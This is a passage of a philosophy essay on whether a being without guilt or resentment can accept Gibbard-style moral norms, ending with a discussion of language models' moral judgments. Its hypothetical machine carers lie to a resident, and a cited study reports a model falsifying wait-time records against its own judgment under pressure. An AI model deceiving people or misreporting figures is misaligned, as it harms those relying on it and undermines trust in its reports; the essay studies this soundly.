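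Harold also discusses Colin and Debbie, who come to think that they ought to find a certain poem by Coleridge sentimental, although they don't. Colin feels pressure to change his mind and Debbie doesn't, so Harold suggests that Colin's attitude may be moral and Debbie's aesthetic. But a man might condemn interracial marriage, come to think his condemnation indefensible, and feel no pressure to give it up. By the same reasoning his attitude would be aesthetic, though he is surely making a moral judgment and being stubborn about it. Harold could instead ask whether the man ought to give it up, since that is how he officially defines compliance. However, answering that question seems to require already knowing that the judgment is moral.

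The test also groups prudential attitudes with moral ones, as Harold admits. He therefore sketches a further difference, that a person with a moral attitude can infer that everyone ought to share it, while a person with a prudential attitude can't. This gives the right result for the woman who accepts a norm against drinking for herself alone, but the wrong one for someone who thinks drinking is irrational for everybody. She thinks everyone should share her view, and she would give it up if she came to disapprove of holding it, but she need not think drinkers do anything wrong.

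Harold allows that emotions might be needed to distinguish attitudes that play the same role in reasoning, and they would help here. The woman who thinks drinking is irrational for everybody doesn't think that drinkers should feel guilty or that anyone should be angry with them. If she began to think that they should feel guilty and others should be indignant, she would have moved from calling drinking foolish to calling it wrong.

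## Could a being that feels neither guilt nor resentment accept norms for them?

The woman who comes to think that drinkers should feel guilty has presumably felt guilty herself, and if she drinks again she will probably feel guilty about that. A being that could never feel guilt or resentment might say the same thing about drinkers and defend it equally well, but its opinion would never change what it felt. For Gibbard, accepting a norm involves normative governance, the norm's influence on what a person does, believes and feels. So one can argue that this being doesn't accept the norm:

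1. To accept a norm for a feeling, a being must have some tendency to have that feeling, or not to have it, as the norm directs.
2. A being without the feeling has nothing for the norm to govern, so it has no such tendency.
3. So a being without guilt and resentment cannot accept norms for guilt and resentment.

Gibbard's writing supports the first step, though not firmly. In 1990 he made governance part of acceptance, and in his 2022 replies he suggests that believing you must feel a certain way perhaps involves some tendency to feel that way. He also thinks there is "a kind of crisis" when what someone feels doesn't match what he thinks he must feel. But when the philosopher Lauren Olin objects that nobody can plan to be amused, Gibbard answers that an opinion about how to feel can have some influence "as we are constructed". That sounds like a fact about human beings, and it might not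 be true of every being that accepts norms. The second step and the conclusion are a reconstruction, since Gibbard is writing about people who already have these feelings.

To accept a norm for a feeling, a being must have feelings that the norm influences, not just feelings that happen to match it. A stone never feels guilty about eating toast, as a sensible norm requires, but it accepts no norm. An affectless being, which has no feelings, likewise conforms to every norm that forbids a feeling and violates every norm that requires one, whatever its opinions are.

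### Three ways of lacking a feeling

A being could lack a feeling such as guilt in several ways. Suppose three characters each read a friend's private letters and later say that it was wrong and that anyone who does it ought to feel guilty. Nora's husband died two weeks ago, and she has felt nothing since. Oscar is fond of his friends and often loses his temper, but he has never felt guilty. The third is an emotionless being that talks, argues and looks after the friend's house.

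| Part of acceptance | Nora | Oscar | Affectless being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avowal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consistency under argument | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Governance of action | Weak while she grieves | Yes | Yes |
| Governance of feeling | Blocked for now | Of anger; of guilt, unclear | None |

The second step is false of Nora, because she has a tendency that grief keeps from showing. If she winces in the spring when she remembers the letters, she was disposed to be governed by the norm all along. Gibbard remarks that governance sometimes prevails and sometimes doesn't, and gives the example of someone who keeps feeling awful about himself although he is convinced that this isn't the way to feel. Nye also distinguishes having a feeling at a given moment from being disposed to have it. A man can be angry with his father in the second sense while enjoying an evening with him.

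Whether Oscar has a tendency to feel guilt depends on why he has never felt it. Perhaps he has never before done anything that he thought called for guilt. He could then still have the tendency, just as a match that nobody has struck can still light. If he feels guilty for the first time about the letters, he had the tendency already. But if he admits one wrong after another, makes amends each time and never feels any guilt, he probably can't feel it.

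In that case the second step is true of Oscar for guilt but still false for resentment. He gets angry when someone reads his sister's letters, and he calms down when he learns that she had asked them to. So part of what he thinks about blame does govern his feelings. If his sister asks why he expects guilt from other people and shows none himself, he can consistently answer that he ought to feel it too and that something is wrong with him.

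The affectless being is the hardest of the three to classify. It tells the friend what it did, offers to make up for it, and stays away from the drawer. When someone points out that it once excused a neighbor who did the same thing, it withdraws the excuse. Only the norms' influence on feeling is missing, and this being has never had that and never will.

Even here, the second step may move too quickly from having no feeling to having no tendency. A thermostat still closes its switch in cold weather after someone removes the boiler. Suppose someone gave the being the capacity for guilt, and it at once felt guilty about the letters, and not about toast, without further learning. Then some state in it had already been ready to produce guilt in the right cases and had lacked only the means. If it instead had to learn from the beginning when to feel guilty, its earlier opinions had no such connection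 with the feeling, and it had only been able to acquire the tendency. The argument is sound for a being that would have to learn. For one that wouldn't, a defender of the argument has to insist that a tendency doesn't count if it could show itself only after a change in how the being is made.

### Settling how to feel in another person's place

Gibbard's later view, on which people can settle how to feel in someone else's exact situation, gives the affectless being another reply. Gibbard can't stand asparagus, but his wife loves it. When he asks how to feel about eating it if he were her, with her tastes, he settles on loving it. He can also require himself to get up early if he were you, even if you are determined to stay in bed. The affectless being could similarly ask how to feel if it were the man in the study, with his upbringing and his capacity for guilt, and settle on feeling guilty.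 It could then require guilt for that case even though it feels no guilt itself.

People form opinions of this kind about actions they could never perform. Suppose a football coach who has never been able to walk says that the goalkeeper should have dived to the left. On Gibbard's theory, she thereby requires herself to dive to the left in the case of being that goalkeeper. Nobody would deny that she has this opinion, even though she will never dive herself.

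But Gibbard explains permitting, requiring and forbidding by their role in bringing about what a person settles on. Someone who has finished deliberating permits herself one or more options, picks one and does it. The coach's opinion about the goalkeeper is the kind of state that plays this role whenever she decides to send on a substitute. If requiring a feeling is similarly a stage on the way to having it, nothing in the affectless being plays that role. Its settling on guilt might then be no more than supposing. A historian of dueling can work out that an officer had to issue a challenge after someone called him a coward. He can apply the code to difficult cases and correct his colleagues about it without accepting any of its rules.

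Gibbard describes an outsider who uses moral words without understanding how other people think with them. The outsider hears others say "must" and assumes that it stands for some property they care about. In Gibbard's view, the outsider's "must" gets its meaning from other speakers, and he is missing the point. He might show this by saying, "Yes, I must feel obligated not to do it, but so what?" The affectless being can instead say that its conclusion does settle how to feel, but that it is unable to feel that way.

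One way to tell settling from supposing is to ask what else would change if the being changed its mind. If the historian decides that the code didn't require a challenge after all, he only corrects a footnote. But imagine that the being looks after a boy who can't sleep because he feels guilty about taking money from his sister. It tells him that he has good reason to feel bad and helps him pay her back. If it then learns that the money was his, it tells him that he has nothing to feel guilty about. So its conclusions about when guilt is apt affect how it treats people's guilt.

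A critic can answer that the being is only following norms for action, such as norms about what to tell children. The historian might find work advising duelists without accepting their code. But he would be telling his clients what the code required, and would have no reason to argue that it was mistaken. The being, however, might argue with everyone in the village that their norms for guilt were too harsh, which is hard to describe as supposing.

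The disagreement is partly about whether accepting a norm is always the same kind of state. Gibbard conjectures that a single state underlies all thoughts about warrant. If he is right, the affectless being may have this state, since norms govern its actions and beliefs. It then needs only to direct the state at guilt, as the coach directs hers at diving. But perhaps there are separate states for acts, beliefs and feelings, each identified by its effect on that kind of response. In that case, the affectless being lacks the state for feelings, though it has the other two.

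A being that lacks only guilt and resentment is in a better position to accept norms for them. It may stop fearing a dog when it sees that the dog is on a chain, and it may feel ashamed of envying a friend and then envy him less. So norms govern some of its feelings. An argument that it can't accept norms for guilt would have to assume that each feeling needs its own state of acceptance, and there is little reason to believe that.

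### Understanding guilt without having felt it

To settle on guilt, the being has to be able to think about it. Nye suggests in a footnote that our ideas of guilt, outrage and feeling obligated come from a common-sense theory about people, and that we can define them the way philosophers such as David Lewis defined the terms of scientific theories. We might start by listing what everyone takes for granted about guilt: people feel it after treating someone badly, it hurts, it moves them to confess, and it usually fades when the other person forgives them. Guilt is then whatever state fits the list well enough. Before anyone had identified Neptune through a telescope, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier could think of it as whatever planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. The affectless being could think about guilt in the same way without having felt it.

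A being that feels neither guilt nor resentment might know that guilt hurts without knowing what the hurt is like. In Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment, a scientist named Mary knows all the physical facts about color vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Many people think she learns something new when she first sees red. But before she leaves the room, she can correctly say that blood is red and argue with someone who denies it. Similarly, the being may be able to say when guilt is apt.

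Not knowing how bad guilt feels is more likely to matter when the being has to judge how much guilt is apt. It might think that someone who returns a library book late should feel guilty for a month. It could learn from people that this is far too much, just as Mary could learn that scarlet is brighter than maroon, but it would need their help more than a person would.

David Hume's account of moral judgment gives feeling a larger part. Sedgwick quotes his claim that "vice entirely escapes you, as long as you consider the object" and that you find it only by looking within yourself and noticing a feeling of disapproval. An affectless being would find no such feeling. Neither would the retired detective, but she still thinks it was wrong to read the letters. She is much like the jaded connoisseur, who can still judge a wine he doesn't enjoy.

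Blackburn describes the connoisseur as having lost his appetite, so he learned to judge wine when he still enjoyed it. This makes him a good model for Nora and the detective, but a doubtful one for a being that has never felt anything. Blackburn also adopts Hume's list of what makes a critic worth listening to, which includes delicate feeling and practice as well as good sense, comparison and freedom from prejudice. The connoisseur once had all of these and has lost only some of the feeling.

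A chemist who has never been able to taste or smell is a closer comparison. She might learn from thousands of expert wine scores which compounds go with high ones, and predict a new bottle's score better than most drinkers could. But when she calls a wine excellent, she is predicting what tasters will say. If the experts all turned against sweet wines, she could revise her predictions, but she couldn't tell whether the experts had noticed something or were following a fashion.

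The affectless being has an advantage over this chemist. Just as the connoisseur can still taste the fruit and the acid in a wine, the being can find out what the man in the study did, what the letters contained and how far the friend had trusted him, because none of these is a feeling. If people began to feel guilty about writing with their left hands, it could ask them whom they had hurt or deceived, and tell them they had nothing to feel guilty about. The chemist can't disagree with the experts in this way. However, the being may have learned from people with feelings that hurting and deceiving are what matter. Someone who agrees with Hume will say that, without those people, it would have had no reason to pick out these features of acts instead of others.

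In *Attitude, Affect, and Authority*, Kalderon defends a view that seems to rule out the connoisseur's kind of judgment in morality. He holds that accepting a moral claim centrally involves affect, and that a person who accepts one "quite literally decides how he feels about things". But he uses "affect" in an unusual sense, to mean a tendency for certain features of a situation to stand out and look like reasons, while others fade or seem outweighed. A good metaphor has a similar effect. Once someone has called Edgar a pear, a listener who finds the remark apt can't help seeing how pear-shaped Edgar is.

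By this definition, the detective can have the relevant affect without any anger, as long as the open drawer catches her eye and the man's curiosity doesn't look to her like a reason for reading the letters. The affectless being could also have much of this affect. Its attention might go straight to the friend's trust, and it might never treat the fact that the letters are interesting as a reason to read them. Kalderon says the reasons stand out vividly in experience, which would rule out a being with no conscious experience. But a being without emotions could still consciously see, hear and think.

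Kalderon's definition also helps explain what the historian of dueling lacks, since an insult never looks to him like a reason to fight. But the definition falls short of what Gibbard needs, because a being could notice the friend's trust and treat it as a reason without having any view about guilt or resentment. Kalderon also thinks that nobody can describe this affect accurately except in moral terms, whereas Gibbard wants to describe the feelings in his theory without using moral terms.

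### Being moved without feeling anything

On Nye's definition of wrongness, which Gibbard now accepts, the question is whether the being can accept norms for feeling obligated. This looks easier than accepting norms for guilt, because feeling obligated partly consists of being motivated, and a being might be motivated without feeling anything. Suppose the affectless being comes across the injured stranger and stays with her even though it has other things to do.

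Someone can be motivated to stay without feeling obligated to, just as a chess player may be strongly motivated to protect her queen but feel no obligation to. Nye argues from the fittingness of the feeling to the fittingness of the motivation, but not the other way round.

But Nye allows that people whose other motives are strong enough need only be disposed to feel obligated. The affectless being might always stay with injured strangers because it has a settled policy of helping people. On Nye's account, it would then lack only the disposition to feel obligated if it were tempted to drop the policy.

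Such a being might have a backup motive. Suppose that whenever its usual policy weakens, a further motive to stay takes over. This motive concerns the stranger herself, so a pill that prevented later guilt wouldn't affect it. Small advantages don't outweigh it, and if the being leaves anyway, the same motive leads it to try to make amends to her. This motive would have most of the effects of Nye's guilt-tinged aversion. Nye says that a feeling one has at a given moment puts pressure on behavior and "at least typically" involves an experience. The word "typically" allows for a feeling of obligation that nobody experiences. One could object that the tinge of guilt makes the aversion moral, and that the being has only a substitute for it.

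An example of Nye's shows how much the substitute could do. Someone feels less obligated to avoid harming animals than people. He reflects that belonging to a species is something like sharing ancestry, and decides that this difference in his feelings isn't fitting. He comes to feel more strongly about animals and starts buying vegan food. The same reasoning could strengthen one of the affectless being's motives and lead it to buy the same food. If that motive counts as a feeling of obligation, the being's norms have something to govern, and the second step of the argument is false on Nye's version.

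Nye also discusses a woman who calls all the usual acts wrong but thinks this has no bearing on what it is fitting to feel obligated to do, and so never tends to feel obligated. He thinks she doesn't really mean "wrong". The affectless being never tends to feel obligated either, but it does think wrongness has a bearing on what to feel, so Nye's view of the woman doesn't settle what to say about the being. In a companion example, another woman calls only harmless things wrong but thinks it fitting to feel obligated not to do them. Nye finds it perfectly intelligible that she thinks them wrong, and he doesn't make this depend on what she herself feels.

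Nye's version helps only with judging acts wrong. To think that the man in the study is to blame, the being would still have to accept norms for guilt and resentment. No motive to leave letters alone can replace resentment toward someone else who reads them.

### What each side has to assume

Someone who answers no must assume that a norm has to be able to govern the very feeling it is about, in the being as it is now. On that assumption, the thermostat without a boiler doesn't count, and neither does the influence of the being's conclusions on how it treats the boy. But the assumption makes some disagreements awkward to explain. Suppose the being and the bystander argue for an hour about whether the man in the study ought to feel guilty, and the being gives way because the bystander mentions something it had overlooked. If the being never accepted any norm for guilt, they must have been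 disagreeing about something other than how to feel, such as what people's norms imply, even if neither of them mentioned people's norms.

Someone who answers yes must assume that a being can understand guilt from the part it plays in people's lives, and that accepting a norm for guilt is the same kind of state as accepting a norm for action. The second assumption depends on Gibbard's conjecture about a single state. It also implies that a norm for feelings usually governs what someone who accepts it feels, but no longer has to. Gibbard would then have to explain why a norm for action must still govern what someone who accepts it does. Sinnott-Armstrong will ask why his man with the unreported betting income can't accept a norm that never affects his actions.

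Mason quotes Gibbard's 1990 remark that "any philosophical analysis strains its concept", so that we learn about a concept by seeing which strains we can choose between. Here the choice is easier to make about some beings than others. Saying that Nora accepts the norm hardly strains the concept, and saying so of a being that lacks only guilt and resentment strains it only a little. For the affectless being, it would help to know whether its conclusions about guilt affect what it does when nobody has asked for its opinion. If they don't, it is hard to see how it differs from the historian.

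## Would the norms of such a being concern only human feelings?

Even if the affectless being can accept norms for guilt and resentment, it is unclear whose feelings those norms would be about. Suppose three carers in a nursing home each lie to a resident, saying that his daughter didn't phone, because helping him to call her back would take half an hour. One is a woman and the other two are machines without feelings. One of the machines later says three things: "That woman's lie was wrong", "My lie was wrong" and "That other affectless machine's lie was wrong".

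When it calls a lie wrong, the machine could be doing any of the following:

- reporting that human beings accept norms requiring guilt and resentment for such lies
- accepting norms for what human beings should feel about them
- accepting norms for what any creature able to feel should feel about them
- accepting norms that also apply to the machine itself

A machine that only reports what human beings accept isn't making a moral judgment. R. M. Hare called this using a moral word in inverted commas. A historian of dueling does much the same when he applies a code he doesn't accept. Such a machine could never think that human beings were all mistaken. If everyone came to believe that lying to old people is fine when it saves time, the machine would have to say that such lies had stopped being wrong.

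Accepting a norm that covers only human feelings is different from describing human beings. A childless man can hold that parents mustn't read their children's diaries. The norm doesn't cover him, but he accepts it and will argue with parents who reject it. Similarly, the machine might hold that human liars ought to feel guilty, whatever most of them think.

It would be odd for the norms to cover only human beings, though. Suppose the Martian who once took more than her share of the water also works at the home, tells the same lie, and can feel guilty about it. It is hard to see why guilt would be apt for the woman but not for the Martian. A machine that had thought about this would probably accept norms for any creature able to feel, and we could check by asking it about the Martian.

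### Three lies

Gibbard's 1990 formula has a guilt clause, about what the person who acted should feel, and a resentment clause, about what others should feel. The table shows which clauses apply to each lie, assuming for now that people can aptly resent a machine.

| Sentence | Norms for human feelings | Norms for any creature able to feel | Norms that also apply to the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
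| "That woman's lie was wrong" | Both clauses | Both clauses | Both clauses |
| "My lie was wrong" | Resentment only | Resentment only | Resentment; guilt only if it can be apt for a being unable to feel it |
| "That other affectless machine's lie was wrong" | Resentment only | Resentment only | Resentment; guilt only if it can be apt for a being unable to feel it |

The woman's lie poses little difficulty for the account. She can feel guilty, the resident can resent her, and anyone who hears about it can be indignant. If the norms also apply to the machine, it should be indignant too, and it can't be. But its judgment is still about a lie for which guilt and resentment are apt, and the retired detective also condemns things without feeling anything.

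When the machine judges its own lie, norms for human feelings can require the resident's resentment, which is a human feeling even when he directs it at a machine. But they can't require the machine to feel guilty. It could consistently say, "He should resent me, but no norm of mine requires me to feel guilty." Since the 1990 formula requires both feelings, the lie would then not be wrong. Gibbard could reply that impartial anger is enough, because he already has to rely mostly on such anger to explain why blameless drivers who feel guilty did nothing wrong.

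The other machine's lie raises the same problem. But if its victim was also a machine, the victim could not resent the lie, although a person who heard of it might be indignant. If only affectless machines were left, they would be accepting norms for feelings that nobody had.

Gibbard's later definition, in terms of feeling obligated, makes the machine's judgment of itself harder to defend. A machine that would never lie might not need the feeling, but this machine did lie, so its lie was wrong only if it should have felt obligated not to tell it. The resident's resentment can't establish that the lie was wrong, because on this definition resentment bears only on blame. Unless some motive of the machine's counts as a feeling of obligation, its judgment of itself depends on whether a feeling can be apt for a being that can't have it.

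### Can guilt be apt for someone who can't feel it?

Suppose a callous man swindles his mother out of her savings and is incapable of feeling guilt. Hardly anyone would conclude that guilt is unwarranted. Most people would think worse of him, and it would be strange if a person could make guilt unwarranted by becoming callous enough.

Inability usually matters for actions, so someone who can't swim doesn't have to swim out to a drowning child. But people don't control their feelings the way they control swimming. Portmore, in *Desert, Control, and Moral Responsibility*, points out that people can't feel guilty simply by intending to. He takes a feeling to be fitting when it represents things accurately, as fear does when its object is a threat.

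Portmore nevertheless thinks some abilities matter. It doesn't seem appropriate for a worm to fear a bird if it can't represent the bird as a threat. He therefore suggests that an attitude is appropriate for someone only if she has the option of forming both the attitude and the representations essential to it. He also holds that a person is blameworthy only if it is appropriate for her to feel guilty. Together, these claims imply that the callous man isn't to blame for the swindle, which is hard to believe.

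A weaker condition would deal with the worm just as well. It would require only that a creature be able to have the thoughts that a feeling contains. The callous man can think that his mother trusted him and that he cheated her, and the machine can think that it deceived the resident to save time, so guilt could be apt for both. Portmore would still object about the machine, because he thinks that guilt represents its own unpleasantness as deserved, and the machine has no unpleasantness to represent. The machine could think only that it would deserve to feel bad if it were able to.

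Gibbard's method of asking what to feel in someone else's exact situation gives no clear answer. When he asks how to feel about asparagus if he were his wife, he includes her tastes. If he must also include the callous man's callousness, he can't conclude that he should feel guilty in that man's place. But he also requires himself to get up early even if he were someone determined to stay in bed, so he doesn't treat everything about a person as a fixed circumstance. He could treat callousness like that determination, as part of what is going wrong. The machine's lack of feeling seems more like a taste for asparagus, since nothing has gone wrong with the machine.

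This suggests a reason not to extend the verdict on the callous man, who lacks something that people normally have, to the machine. According to a discussion published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, there is no external reason why all rational creatures should share human emotional responses, and a creature without them need not be defective, even from an evolutionary point of view.

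However, a feeling can be apt even for someone who, through no fault of her own, cannot feel it. Neuroscientists have studied a woman known as S.M., who hardly ever feels fear because a rare disease destroyed her amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear. She reported feeling none even when a man held a knife to her throat. Fear was still apt, because the man was dangerous. By the same reasoning, the lie could merit guilt from the machine even though nobody would blame the machine for not feeling it.

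The comparison with S.M. is imperfect, because she belongs to a species that feels fear and knows what the rest of us would have felt. Saying that a lie merits guilt from whoever told it is also different from saying that the liar must feel guilty, which would make not feeling it unfitting. A stone's lack of guilt is neither fitting nor unfitting, because it isn't a response to anything. The callous man, however, responds to his mother's ruin with a shrug, and that indifference may be what people find so objectionable. If the machine tells the resident the truth and helps him call his daughter, it lacks guilt but isn't indifferent in the same way. So the callous man's case supports "The machine must feel guilty" less than it first seems to.

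Wallin argues in *Affective Engagement* that emotions express a person's cares and commitments, and that whether an emotion is fitting depends on who has it. This rival view of aptness reverses the usual verdicts. Guilt might not be fitting for the callous man if he cares nothing for his mother, and it might be more fitting for a machine committed to honesty, if a being without feelings can have commitments in Wallin's sense. Most people will find the claim about the machine easier to accept than the claim about the man.

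Gibbard's theory allows the machine to accept a norm that requires guilt of every liar, including itself. But after each of its lies, the machine would then have to think that it must feel guilty and never will. Limiting the norm to creatures able to feel avoids this result without excusing the callous man, if "able to feel" means belonging to a kind that normally can. With that limit, however, the machine's judgment "My lie was wrong" depends entirely on resentment, and on Gibbard's later definition it is false unless the machine had some other way of feeling obligated.

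### Can resentment be apt toward a machine?

The main reason for thinking that the carer, like a printer, does not merit resentment comes from Darwall's view that blame addresses a demand to its target and "comes with an RSVP". On this view, the resident who resents the lie also asks the liar to acknowledge the resident's authority to demand the truth.

Dill and Darwall, in *Moral Psychology as Accountability*, contrast blame with contempt, which judges that a person falls short of some standard but doesn't call on him to answer for it. They think a wrongdoer answers blame by holding himself accountable. He must accept that he did wrong, feel guilty rather than merely believe he is, and make the standard he violated his own. Often he will also admit his guilt to others, take steps to avoid doing it again, show that he means it, accept punishment and compensate the victim.

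The machine could do everything on this list except feel guilty. It could admit that it had no right to deceive the resident, change how it plans its rounds, and sit with him while he calls his daughter. But Dill and Darwall say that holding oneself accountable always requires guilt, so on their view the machine still wouldn't be fully holding itself accountable.

An incomplete answer doesn't obviously make the demand inapt. People resent swindlers who will never repent, and parents who are dead. Darwall can reply that these people could at least have answered fully at some time, whereas the machine never could. Yet the machine understands the demand and can meet most of it, so it is a much better candidate for blame than a printer. If guilt matters because it shows that the wrongdoer accepts the victim's authority, perhaps the machine could show this in other ways.

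According to Strawson, people who stop resenting someone altogether take an objective attitude toward him, seeing him as someone to manage, treat or train. They may still fear him, pity him or even love him in some ways, but they don't feel grateful to him. Strawson expects us to take this attitude toward someone who is incapable of guilt or similar attitudes toward himself.

The machine seems to fit that description. But Strawson says that we can't really reason with someone toward whom our attitude is wholly objective, and one can reason with this machine. If the woman points out that it condemned her for the same lie, it may withdraw the excuse it made for itself. Strawson was thinking of human beings, in whom a complete lack of guilt usually comes with other problems. He also observes that we sometimes take the objective attitude toward ordinary adults, to escape the strains of involvement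 or out of curiosity. So suspending resentment doesn't show that it would have been inapt.

Philosophers have debated similar questions about psychopaths, usually with a simplified figure in mind, a rational person who can't see anyone else's pain as a reason not to cause it. Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, criticizes David Shoemaker's argument that psychopaths lack certain emotions, are therefore insensitive to moral reasons, and so are not criminally responsible. Finlay argues that it is ambiguous what the emotional deficit is and what insensitivity to reasons amounts to, and that once these ambiguities are removed, either the steps no longer follow from one another or the evidence contradicts them. The difference between lacking emotion and being insensitive to reasons matters for the machine, which lacks all emotion but can still recognize that the resident wants to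 talk to his daughter and count this as a reason to help him.

Gary Watson thinks that a psychopath can be cruel and not just dangerous, because his acts reflect what he is like, but that we can't hold him accountable, because he lacks the capacity for "moral reciprocity or mutual recognition" (Talbert 2021, *Psychopaths and Symmetry*). *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* also separates these two kinds of responsibility, and assesses accountability by whether a person can recognize and respond to reasons.

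Dana Nelkin denies that psychopaths are even cruel. She uses Watson's example of Psychlops, a creature whose only practical judgments concern what tastes good. If it eats you, it shows no respect for your life, but it is too simple to despise you. Nelkin thinks a psychopath is more like Psychlops than he appears. She also imagines a psychopath who enjoys watching other people have a good time and so makes them happy. He isn't kind, she argues, because he doesn't do it for their sake, and by the same reasoning a psychopath who enjoys causing pain isn't cruel.

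Talbert thinks that we can aptly resent psychopaths. Suppose two people injure you to get something they want, and neither considers whether this is justified. One of them could have seen that it wasn't, and the other is a psychopath who couldn't. Talbert doubts that this unused ability can make resentment apt toward the first person but not the psychopath. If resentment is apt only toward people who knowingly reject a moral claim, then it also isn't apt toward many ordinary wrongdoers who never thought about the claim. As a fallback, he suggests that even if resentment proper requires its target to understand morality, a closely related emotion doesn't. We feel that emotion toward a rational agent who has deliberately set himself against our interests without justification.

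Talbert's argument is persuasive about the two injurers, but the case for resenting the machine doesn't depend on it. Nelkin and Watson exempt psychopaths for being unable to take other people's interests as reasons in the right way. The machine knew why the phone call mattered, counted this as a reason to help, and lied anyway to save half an hour. It resembles the clear-eyed wrongdoer whom both Nelkin and Talbert consider open to resentment. The remaining objection to resenting the machine is Strawson and Darwall's requirement that it be able to feel guilt.

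A critic might say that the machine isn't conscious, so it only appears to take anything as a reason. Semler (2025) notes that skeptics about artificial moral agents often appeal to a lack of consciousness, but argues that a being could have the core capacities for moral agency without being conscious. In any case, a being without emotions might still be conscious.

Gibbard has less trouble than Darwall here, because he identifies anger by what causes it and what it makes people do, and doesn't define it as including a demand for guilt. If the resident's anger makes the machine tell him the truth, and then dies down, it has had most of its usual effects. Gibbard could treat Talbert's fallback emotion as resentment for his purposes.

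Even if Darwall is right that nobody can aptly blame the machine, its lie might still be wrong. His formula allows for wrong acts that are excused, and one could count the inability to feel guilt as an excuse. The machine had a standard against lying and could have used it, so it is reasonable to say that it did wrong but we can't blame it. It would be a mistake to say the same of a cat that kills a mouse slowly, because the cat has no standard by which it could have ruled out killing slowly.

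### What would remain without guilt and resentment

Even if these arguments fail, and neither guilt nor resentment is apt when a machine lies, the machine could still accept norms for action. It could conclude that lying made no sense, because the resident's hearing from his daughter mattered more than half an hour, and act differently next time. That conclusion would be a judgment of wide morality. The machine could also think it bad that the resident is lonely.

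If the machine couldn't accept norms for guilt and resentment, it would have to judge the woman's lie in this way too. It could call the lie a very bad choice, much worse than taking the slow lift. But it couldn't say that the lie was a different kind of failing, one that the resident had grounds to resent.

It would also have trouble with what people owe one another. Suppose the machine promises to bring the resident a book, and he later releases it from the promise. Darwall holds that the release removes both the obligation and the moral reason the promise gave. If bringing the book had instead become very burdensome, that might have removed the obligation but left the moral reason. The machine could follow a norm of keeping its promises until someone releases it. But without the idea of blame, it couldn't explain that the resident, by releasing it, gives up the standing to complain if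 the book never comes.

Darwall bases several other moral ideas on obligation. On his account, a moral reason is a consideration that tends to make an act obligatory, and a morally good motive is one that responds to such reasons. A nurse who stays all night with a frightened patient after her shift ends does more than her duty. The machine could think that staying was best and that few people would have done it. But to think that she went beyond her duty, it would need to know what people could have blamed her for not doing.

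The result is most awkward if the machine judges human beings by narrow morality and machines only by wide morality. It would then say that the woman did wrong but that it had itself merely chosen badly. It could defend this by pointing out that she can feel guilty and it can't. But the resident missed the same call from his daughter in both cases, and he might reasonably ask why only the woman had wronged him.

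## Do language models meet the conditions for accepting such norms?

Language models are real, unlike the machines in the nursing home, and already give people moral advice and carry out tasks for them. A language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on a vast amount of human writing. Developers then train it further to answer as a helpful assistant, and some let it take actions such as sending emails. If someone describes the man in the study to such a model, it will probably answer that he was wrong to read the letters. On Gibbard's theory, this answer expresses a moral judgment only if some state in the model leads it both to avow a norm and to be guided by it. These models may not be examples of the affectless being, because nobody has shown that they feel nothing.

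### Are a model's moral statements stable?

A villager who changed his mind about sharing the river whenever someone rephrased the question would hardly be avowing a norm. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, for this kind of wavering, using short scenarios in which someone has a motive to break a moral norm. In one, Dana works in the office of a hospital that gets a bonus if emergency patients wait less than 30 minutes on average. The average was 38 minutes, and Dana's job depends on the bonus. She can report 38 minutes, adjust some handwritten records to get 29, or ask for more time. The model reasoned about the case and then chose the option it judged right.

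When Reblitz-Richardson reworded the scenarios, the model picked a different option in 30 percent of them. In 20 percent, it switched between an option that broke the norm and one that didn't. Even when the wording stayed the same, its answers were unstable in 74 of 208 scenarios. Larger models may be more consistent, and some of the scenarios may have been hard to judge. But the model had no settled position to avow on the scenarios where its answers changed.

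Avowal requires some response to reasons as well as stability, since a parrot's statements are stable too. In another 40 scenarios, a user disagreed with the model without offering new evidence, and in 34 of them its final answer did not noticeably change. This suggests that the model doesn't readily give in to disagreement alone, but a merely stubborn model would have done equally well. A fuller test would also give the model good reasons to change its answer and check whether it did.

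Few researchers have tested what language models base their moral verdicts on. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar 2026) surveys 69 papers that evaluate the models' moral competence. All but one assessed the models' verdicts, and three quarters compared them with a reference standard, such as people's answers. Only a third examined whether models give weight to the morally relevant features of a case. Almost all the papers used scenarios whose writers had already picked out those features. Snoswell and colleagues want researchers to give models unsorted information instead, and to assess their reasoning as well as their verdicts.

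A question that says "A man secretly reads his friend's private letters" makes the expected answer obvious. A harder test would mention the letters only in passing, in a long account of an afternoon at the friend's house. Researchers could then change one detail at a time. The model's verdict should change if the friend has gone missing and the letters may show where he is, but not if the drawer holding them is a different color. A model that passed many such tests would be doing much of what a villager does when he defends a position.

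Even that would not persuade Dogkas (2026), in *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism*. Mechanical expressivism is the view that language models have no moral attitudes of their own and only express a statistical average of the attitudes in their training text. Dogkas borrows John Searle's argument that a program manipulates symbols by their form alone and so can't understand what they mean. On this view, a model's "wrong" is at best like what Hare called an inverted-commas use of the word. Dogkas also worries that people who rely on such models for moral reasoning will lose touch with minority opinions, which the averaging filters out.

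It is odd to call this expressivism, since to express an attitude is to express one's own, not the average attitude of a group. Dogkas starts from Ayer's emotivism and concludes that a model without an inner life has nothing to express. Gibbard would ask instead whether the model avows norms and is governed by them. It matters little to that question that the model got its attitudes from other people's writing, since children get theirs from their parents and can later use them to criticize their parents.

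A model may still be predicting other people's verdicts rather than giving its own. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes a method that separates what an observer should do, what people would do and what the model itself would do. To test Dogkas's view, one would also need to ask the model what most people think the observer should do. If the model's own verdict always matched its answer to that question, Dogkas's view would have some support. If the two differed, and the model could explain why most people were mistaken, it would be harder to say that the model only reflects average opinion.

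### Does a model do what it calls right?

In a new version, Reblitz-Richardson told the model that it was Dana and made it choose without reasoning first. Although the model had judged that Dana should report the true figure, it entered 29 minutes in 20 out of 32 attempts.

To see how much of this came from the pressure, Reblitz-Richardson wrote versions of the scenarios without it, so that Dana had no bonus or job to lose. The main analysis covered scenarios in which the model at least sometimes chose the forbidden option. The model mostly acted against its own judgment in 19 percent of these with the pressure and 10 percent without it, but the uncertainty range for the difference included zero. A finer measure, based on the probability the model gave each option, showed a smaller but clearer effect of about 5 percentage points. The effect was about 8 points in scenarios where the model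 gave the same judgment in every wording, so unstable judgments don't explain it.

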